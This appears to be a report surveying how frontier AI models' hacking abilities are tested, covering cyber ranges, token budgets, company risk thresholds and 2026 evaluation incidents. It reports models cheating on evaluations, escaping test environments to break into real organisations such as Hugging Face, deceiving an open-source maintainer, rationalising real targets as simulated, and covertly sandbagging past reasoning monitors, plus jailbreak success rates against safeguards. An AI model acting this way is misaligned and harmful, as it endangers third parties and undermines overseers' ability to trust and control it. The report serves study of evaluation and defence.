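The first two made the attack easier. The others could make it easier or harder. A small, tidy network is simpler to explore, but a large one has more mistakes for an attacker to exploit, and it has employees the attacker can deceive.

The lack of internet access and human help held the models back. UK AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" and noted that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

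Irregular reached a more reserved conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. It judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the models' success against Zero Energy, because "hardened" has no agreed threshold and Zero Energy had some of its protections off and an unintended opening. A company with the same design but without those two problems, and with people watching the network, would be a harder target than Zero Energy. Nobody has published a test of the Astra models against such a network, so how much harder is unknown.

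### AgentCyberRange

Researchers at Fudan University in China have built ranges with some of the features that UK AISI's lack. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight simulated company networks with 156 internal computers in total. Each network has between 15 and 23 computers, which makes it about the size of The Last Ones, and differs from it mainly in what it contains and who can use it.

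Of the 156 computers, 113 are decoys that lead nowhere. A model has to work out which machines are worth attacking, as an intruder in a real company would. Some ranges run anti-virus software that blocks common attack tools. Some computers restart from time to time, which cuts off an attacker who has not set up a way to get back in. In some ranges, an AI agent plays the defender, monitoring the network and responding to suspicious behaviour. None of UK AISI's three published ranges had an active defender.

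Liu and colleagues also made their ranges public, so other researchers can repeat the tests, but later models may have memorised the solutions. UK AISI has kept The Last Ones private.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether models can gain initial access to a network. It contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, and 18 of the vulnerabilities were zero-days when the researchers assembled the set. UK AISI's results mostly don't measure this skill, because The Last Ones gives models their initial access and the setup error in Zero Energy had a similar effect.

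Liu and colleagues tested six models, each with a scaffold made for coding, and gave each model three attempts per task. Software checked the target systems for evidence of success, so a model could not earn credit just by claiming it. GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold performed best. Inside the networks, it reached an average of 31.7% of the targets, or 43.9% counting every target reached in at least one of the three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15.0%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6 was last with 5.7%. On the web applications, GPT-5.5 averaged 16.1%.

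The researchers repeated the tests with hints to find out where the models were failing. The most generous hints listed the network's weaknesses. With these, GPT-5.5's average rose to 46.3% of the targets inside the networks, so finding weaknesses was evidently only part of its difficulty. Models spent much of their effort on computers with no exploitable flaw, and after taking over a computer they often failed to search it for the information they needed to continue.

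On the web applications, exploration was the main obstacle. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the vulnerabilities that were two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those that were six away. Results also varied widely between attempts. In one attempt at a range, the model failed to take over a computer with a standard tool, but in another it wrote its own exploit and succeeded.

These scores are lower than the Zero Energy results partly because the models were older. Neither Mythos Preview nor any Astra model was tested. The time limit probably lowered the scores too. Liu and colleagues stopped every attempt after two hours, and even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than twice that long. A slow but reliable model would do badly under this limit, so the scores are better evidence about fast attacks than about what an attacker with more time could achieve.

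Safeguards also affected the results. Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 attempts inside the networks, and the researchers excluded those attempts from its score. UK AISI avoided this problem on Zero Energy by testing models with their cyber safeguards disabled, an option outside researchers rarely have.

### Models that set off alarms

AgentCyberRange's most useful finding for defenders is that the models repeatedly triggered honeypots, which are fake systems set up to reveal intruders, and left warnings in the logs. An attentive security team would have had many chances to detect them. Basic protection was often not enough to stop the models. When anti-virus software removed a model's tools, the model could sometimes adapt them and regain access.

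Newer models may not be much better at staying hidden. In Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If that pattern holds, the gap between them would be smaller on a monitored network than on Zero Energy, where noisy activity carried no penalty. However, this is one company's result on short challenges, and a model that rarely has a reason to avoid detection in tests may behave differently if told to.

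### PACEbench

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has expanded another set of simulated environments, PACEbench, to test whether a model can carry out an attack from the first exploration to the final objective. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 17 complex scenarios that the laboratory added, for a total of 32 environments of four types. Like AgentCyberRange, PACEbench is also meant to test how a model adapts to defensive countermeasures. The study included 13 models available by the end of January 2026, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and eight models from Chinese developers. It therefore covers a wider variety of developers than UK AISI's published range results.

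The study found that models quickly solved short hacking tasks of easy and moderate difficulty but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they did not correct their errors or change strategy. Less than a year later, the Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and repaired their own tools on Zero Energy. The strongest models no longer had the weakness that the Shanghai researchers identified, but the two results do not measure a rate of progress because the tests and models were different.

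The same study used simulated attacks to improve defence. One model attacked a system, another repaired it, and the two repeated the process. The researchers concluded that this competition made repairs more likely to succeed, which gives defenders a reason to want access to models that are good at attacking.

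## Errors in the tests and incidents during testing

A hacking score is too low if testers stop a model before it has finished or give it a task that nobody could solve. It is too high if the model gets the answer without doing the hacking. In the summer of 2026, impossible tasks and cheating also led to models breaking into the systems of real organisations during tests.

### Stopping a model too early

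Limits on tokens or turns keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 these limits seldom changed the result, because most models got stuck well before reaching them. For UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true. Each tested models from November 2025 and older ones on part of its private collection of hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so both used software that condensed the earlier part of an attempt to make room for more.

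All the models did better with a larger token budget, but the newer ones kept improving up to higher limits. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times those that were typical in the field. They solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, UK AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, so each one adds about five points. Raising the rate from 5% to about 10% therefore takes 2 million extra tokens, but raising it from 30% to about 35% would take 50 million extra.

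At the 50 million limit, an attempt cost UK AISI around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Testing is expensive because a reliable score requires many tasks and several attempts at each, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a sensible guide to what an attack would cost, but a tester who stopped at that budget would miss the tasks that models solve late.

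The samples were too small to establish exact success rates, and the study could not fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds'. But the pattern also appears on simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Performance rose steadily each time the budget was multiplied, and the researchers saw no plateau.

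### How a limit slows the apparent pace of progress

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from summer 2026, recorded the fewest tokens that any model had needed for each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software engineering tasks. A task that would take a skilled person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model with a budget of less than 30 million tokens finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

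A low token limit holds back newer models most, because they are the ones that can do long tasks. UK AISI calculated cyber time horizons at 80% reliability with its usual 2.5 million tokens and again with 50 million. With the higher limit, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and the estimate for the most capable models rose from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite in May would have taken an expert 12 hours.

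For models from the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a trend 60% steeper would double it every 2.9 months. The 2.9-month figure only illustrates how much a doubling time can depend on the budget testers choose, because UK AISI's 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period.

Larger token budgets don't help on every test. On a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

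Test results also depend on the rules for using a budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed models 5 million to 30 million tokens and up to 999 submissions per attempt, and ended an attempt if three submissions in a row meant the same thing. These rules suit hacking tasks better than exam questions, because a model has almost no chance of guessing a flag but can get an exam question right by guessing repeatedly.

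More tokens cannot help with a task that has no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that none of the company's models had answered correctly before July 2026, and that some tasks may have no known solution. If all 198 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 78%.

### Scores that a model has not earned

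In July 2026 UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which defines cheating as pursuing a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Common forms included searching the internet for solutions, attacking a computer that was not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

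The analysis covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often, and UK AISI takes this as a sign that the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability.

UK AISI used another language model to look for these attempts in the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions. Staff refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases they had already found by hand. It can still miss cheating, so the rates are lower bounds.

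Simpler checks for cheating did not work well. When UK AISI asked the models about their behaviour, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

UK AISI reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no cheating has raised a score. That assurance depends on the reviewers' ability to recognise cheating. The score also depends on how testers count the cheating they catch. For example, a model that makes 100 attempts, succeeds honestly in 50 and cheats in 14 would score 64% if the cheating works and nobody notices, 50% if the testers count those 14 attempts as failures, and 58% if they exclude them.

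CAISI, which tests models for the US government, has found the same problem. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI searched its old test logs with a similar tool. Models had found solutions they were not meant to see, and had satisfied the marking software without doing the task as intended. People confirmed each case of successful cheating. The logs are better evidence that cheating occurs than of which model cheats most, because CAISI had collected them for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts on different tests.

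Review takes time and does not always make a result usable. According to UK AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of UK AISI's own tests, a setup mistake had made the task impossible, and the model went outside the institute's systems to try to reach its evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but UK AISI wrote that it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

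### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the system accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It fixed the flaws used in the attack, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose model was responsible.

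Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done it while looking for the solutions to ExploitGym, a test they were taking. The models ran with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. An internal research model carried out most of the attack. Models also got into four accounts on other outside services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

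The 198 unsolved tasks contributed heavily to this, making up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another through a channel they were not supposed to have. Most of the models had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but after reading about ExploitGym online, they expected the marking software to also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not, so those flags would have passed and the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved the models' scores.

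OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. One of its teams saw unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who later responded did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July the models' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing. It did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July.

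OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. SecurityWeek reports that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The company also isolated its test environments more strictly and took the research model out of use. It estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, although it had used what it learned from this incident to improve the monitors.

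METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated independently at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the early warnings and the last week of activity inside OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers spent six days at the company and believe better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

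Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders access to AI capabilities that the public does not have.

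### Real targets in simulated exercises

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts its search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

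In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and the model then got into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it identified the target as real. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

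All four cases occurred in test environments that Irregular built. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the models with internet access, although the models were told in their prompts that they had none. In the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target also shared its name with a real company's website, which Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes to human error.

CyberScoop reported a similar problem at a private cybersecurity tester. SecurityWeek lists Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies whose models hacked real systems during evaluations.

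### UK AISI's incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, with 122 runs in total. When staff investigated, they found that a model had acted against real people or organisations on the internet in ten of those runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

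In the most serious incident, a model tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Models also sent harmful files and deceptive messages to real people. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. OpenAI says in its account of the Sol run that the model's setup did not work and that its actions were not needed to complete the task.

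UK AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July. Staff later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the models had left behind and notify the users the models had contacted.

Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unauthorised actions, compared with one of the 35 Sol runs. However, the runs were not fully independent. One model left public messages and instructions that models in later runs found and used, so a single early decision may have increased the count. Capability scores can have the same problem, because a success in one run may depend on work from another.

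In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to treat the task as impossible to solve within the rules. UK AISI thinks this encouraged riskier behaviour. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because some models did the same when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

### Whether the models knew the targets were real

Anthropic at first treated its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intended. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and they often described the real systems as simulated. Anthropic revised this view in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from different points in its run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when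 the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

UK AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results.

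These experiments are difficult to interpret because a model inside a replica is correct when it calls its targets simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that testers should still treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because the model would have given the same kind of poor justification in a real system. Anthropic is more cautious about generalising. In Anthropic's own replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. But in September UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

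A model's false account of its situation can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's incorrect reasoning that no real systems were involved. Monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour.

### Realism and containment

UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its July tests. The models needed it to download tools, and a capable human attacker would have it, so testing without it could underestimate what a model can do. The institute also had the developers' filters switched off to measure what the models could do without them. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

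Together, these conditions removed the barriers that would have stopped the models from attacking outsiders. Anthropic found that the filters on its publicly available Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But filters that block hacking also block much of what a capability test is supposed to measure, so testers who need them off have to rely more on containment.

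By October, open internet access was no longer standard in UK AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI now requires a reason for granting access and is building network controls that allow only what a test needs. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved within the rules, and monitoring that can stop an action during a test. On 1 October it published an update on these security changes and the remaining work.

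Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to take similar precautions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says they should cut off internet access by default, confirm that tasks are solvable and state which systems are in scope. Before testing starts, they should have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision. In prompts, they should instruct the model not to use the internet rather than tell it that it has no access. If it does have access, it may mistake a real website for part of the simulation.

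Tighter controls can lower scores. A model without internet access can't look up information that a real attacker could, and a monitor that mistakenly ends a run cuts the model's attempt short, as too small a token budget would. Testers can account for mistaken stops by reporting how many runs they stopped, but the effect of removing internet access is harder to measure without restoring it.

A closed environment also has to contain the model inside it, and OpenAI's did not. Earlier in July, UK AISI used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, and each found something worth fixing. That exercise could not have prevented the incident later that month, because the models in that incident used internet access the institute had given them.

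Outside testers had no common security standard to follow. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes a May 2026 study by Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The study found that outside testers' access to models varied widely between companies and countries, and that there was no shared framework for granting it.

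UK AISI's later tests on Zero Energy ran without internet access, so the setup error there exposed only systems inside the simulation.

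## How AI companies test their own models and set thresholds

A developer usually tests a model before any outsider does, and it decides what the results mean for release. The largest companies have published rules for that decision, called frontier AI frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares their sections on hacking. The forum is an industry body, so its report gives the companies' own view of where they agree and what they find difficult.

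### From test results to a decision

Under a typical framework, a company first defines a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. It then gathers evidence on whether a model has reached that level. If it has, the company must strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model, and in some cases before developing it further.

Most companies use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum considers capability a better guide to risk than computing power, and easier to measure than risk itself. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to check, but more computing power doesn't always mean more danger. A limit on risk, such as a maximum probability of a certain loss, would address the danger more directly, but nobody can estimate that probability reliably. Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes instead,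 such as the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network.

The forum recommends testing a model before the company adds safeguards, to find its maximum ability, then with safeguards on, and again as close to release as possible. It lists several abilities that would strongly suggest danger, including discovering a zero-day, writing complex malware and attacking a hardened target without help. It also advises companies to combine many kinds of evidence, because one test is unlikely to be conclusive. But it admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough, so even a company that runs every test well may have to rely on judgement.

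### How the thresholds compare

Most cyber thresholds describe one of two dangers. A model might let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it might carry out a whole attack alone. The table gives three companies' definitions, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded them in January 2026.

| Company | Level | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model removes bottlenecks to larger-scale hacking, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" |
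| OpenAI | Critical | Without human help, the model develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems, or it carries out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal |
| Anthropic | Cyber operations | "The ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | The model "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

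OpenAI's definitions are the easiest to test, because they specify the kind of target and how much the model must do alone. Google DeepMind's definition depends on expected harm, which a hacking test can't measure by itself.

Anthropic does not treat its definition as a binding threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has formal thresholds in other fields, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's system cards, which report on each model's tests and safeguards, deal with hacking separately from the risks the policy covers, so no hacking test result commits the company in advance to a particular safeguard.

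Even the more specific definitions leave room for interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies don't share a definition of words such as "significant" and "material", and that they agree little on which security practices make a target well protected. Companies also consider different attackers. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, while most others focus on people with low skill. Frameworks generally leave out state-backed groups, which could do the most harm, although Microsoft's highest level covers expert attackers with ample resources. The forum also leaves open how to compare a small benefit to thousands of beginners with a large benefit to one capable group. One company could therefore judge a model to be over its threshold while another judged an equally capable model to be under.

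### Why OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be Critical

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, presents the evidence from automated tests and longer trials supervised by experts.

OpenAI had to replace most of its automated tests. It retired the two it had used to judge whether a model had reached the High level, because models now solve nearly all of their tasks. It adopted four public benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and wrote two tests of its own. It ran a revised, 869-task version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline throughout, which makes cheating and escape harder.

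In the card, OpenAI also explains Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench. It gave the model five attempts at each of the 41 flaws and awarded full marks if the model ran its own code in any attempt, so Astra must have done so on all 41. Mythos Preview had managed 18 in three attempts, or 21 with occasional hints, according to The Decoder. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one that it recalled and that was already public. OpenAI gives this as an example of how memory may have inflated the score.

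Sandbox Bench, one of OpenAI's own tests, has 22 tasks that use software similar to what OpenAI runs internally. Astra solved 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. The models are much less likely to have solved these tasks from memory, because all but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days.

The supervised trials bear most directly on the Critical definition. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. The model had source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself. Experts watched for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not let them offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the tested browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took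 another 12 hours. Astra also turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control within 12 hours.

These results are very strong, but the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and the trials covered only two. OpenAI's conclusion is therefore partly an extrapolation, supported by the other zero-days that Astra found during testing. Astra's later success on UK AISI's Zero Energy network is evidence that it also meets the second half of the definition, which covers attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal, although some of the network's protections were off.

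OpenAI placed two smaller models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, at High. It released them with the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors, while Astra needed new ones. The level a company assigns therefore affects which safeguards a model gets, and a model mistakenly rated below the threshold would have too little protection.

A company can also make that mistake if the model deliberately does badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous subjects and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, while for GPT-5.6 Sol it caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would sandbag without being told to. It also gives no reason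 to doubt the Critical judgement, since a model can't fake a working exploit by trying less hard. But it does make a low score from a future model weaker evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

### What the Critical level required

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August. It introduced monitoring after the break-in. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and required an alignment test before staff could use the model widely. OpenAI announced the Critical judgement on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

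OpenAI could still release a model that crossed even the highest threshold, but the decision then depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, rather than on how capable the model was. The company considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm: a malicious person could use it, or the model could attack something without authorisation.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier then flags conversations about hacking, and a second model checks those and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts that look dangerous. Another monitor guards against unauthorised actions by checking the model's reasoning and actions, and it can pause or end a task. Because this monitor runs while the model is working, OpenAI warns that harm could occur before it intervenes.

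In a test of refusals without the other layers of protection, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to bypass refusals and get hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one prompt in twelve still worked on Astra. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat its earlier models. To check whether the improvement was more general, OpenAI drew half of the prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used in Astra's training.

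Four private companies then tried to break the safeguards as a whole, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Those searches had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The outside testers had less information, though they learned which layer had blocked them. Under the safeguards, Astra completes only 2.4% of ordinary users' requests to build a working demonstration of a flaw, compared with 92% of requests from defenders in OpenAI's trusted access programme.

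OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The full report they used is not public, partly because it contains details that could help attackers.

### How Anthropic sets safeguards without a threshold

Anthropic compares each new model with earlier ones. When it released Claude Sonnet 5, for example, Anthropic found the model much less capable at hacking than Mythos 5 and somewhat less capable than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It therefore gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on the two Opus models.

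Anthropic releases each of its most capable models under two names. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Fable has strong safeguards in hacking and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos has more permissive safeguards and organisations must apply for access.

Anthropic's models have improved at hacking with each of these releases. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview. In September, it said that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were its strongest models overall at hacking, and that they matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal tests. These included ExploitBench, ExploitGym, and tests based on the Firefox browser and on flaws in open-source software. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so it did not judge whether these results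 crossed one.

Whether a powerful model can be released to the public then depends on Fable's safeguards. The security news outlet SC Media reported Anthropic's figures for the first version, Fable 5. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get the model to carry out a hacking task, and could go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded in 5.4% of cases against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. The company also offered the public rewards for breaking the safeguards. In about 100,000 attempts, participants found two jailbreaks that worked on a single task and none that worked across many kinds of request.

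The comparative method avoids arguments over words like "significant", and it lets Anthropic respond to a small increase in ability before a model reaches a threshold. But if the safeguards on an earlier model were too weak, the safeguards on a new model of similar ability will be too weak as well. Outsiders also can't tell in advance what result would lead Anthropic to withhold a model or delay its release.

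### What an outside evaluator adds

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra poses a meaningful risk to real systems but had no success against fully hardened targets. This conclusion draws heavily on FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Irregular plants no flaws in these products, so a model has to find existing ones itself. Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

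Astra found zero-days in several widely used products. It took control of the server process of a popular open-source database. It also found a way for a phone app with read-only access to text messages to change or delete them. In a common browser, it ran its own code, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

Irregular groups the challenges by expected difficulty, but its predictions were not very accurate. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top group, called Elite, but with so few challenges, a model that could solve a third of them on average would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

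On longer attacks with several stages, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. OpenAI says Irregular estimated that each Astra success cost about a third as much as a Sol success, assuming equal prices per token.

Irregular and OpenAI reached different conclusions about hardened targets. Both parts of the Critical definition require success against well-protected systems, which OpenAI's experts saw and Irregular did not. The two may have tested different products, allowed different amounts of effort or meant different things by "hardened". The case for Critical would have been weaker with only Irregular's results. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of the evidence, and the outside assessment shows that this choice was not obvious.

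Neither company says in its account of this work who paid for it or whether OpenAI had to approve what Irregular published, so readers can't tell whether Irregular was free to publish a finding that OpenAI disliked. Irregular writes that it worked with OpenAI and praises the company's commitment to testing. But it also published a separate assessment, with results by difficulty and its own conclusion, which is more than a developer's summary would give. It withheld technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in products people use. Irregular also works for other organisations in this small field, including UK AISI and Anthropic.

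### The objection that companies grade their own work

A company that profits from releasing a model also sets the threshold, chooses most of the tests, and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic's judgements under its Responsible Scaling Policy are ultimately "a function of vibes". In his account, the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up, and then decides whether they have gone up enough. On biological weapons, he asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He thinks the method usually leads to good decisions, although he rejected Anthropic's conclusion about the automation of AI research. His complaint applies at least as much to hacking, for which Anthropic has not set a threshold.

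A company may be biased towards exaggerating its model's dangerous abilities, and not only towards calling it safe, because a reputation for such abilities can attract customers and attention. Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI checked this with an index that combines several hacking benchmarks and found that the model was a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code. Some of the sceptics had been describing an earlier version of the model.

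According to the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' reply is that judgement is unavoidable while the science is young, and that in-house testers know how a model was built and trained. The forum concedes that these testers can have blind spots because of where they work, and sees outside assessors as a way to widen coverage. Companies have also let others check their results. For example, Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench but gave the benchmark's creators every result and transcript to verify.

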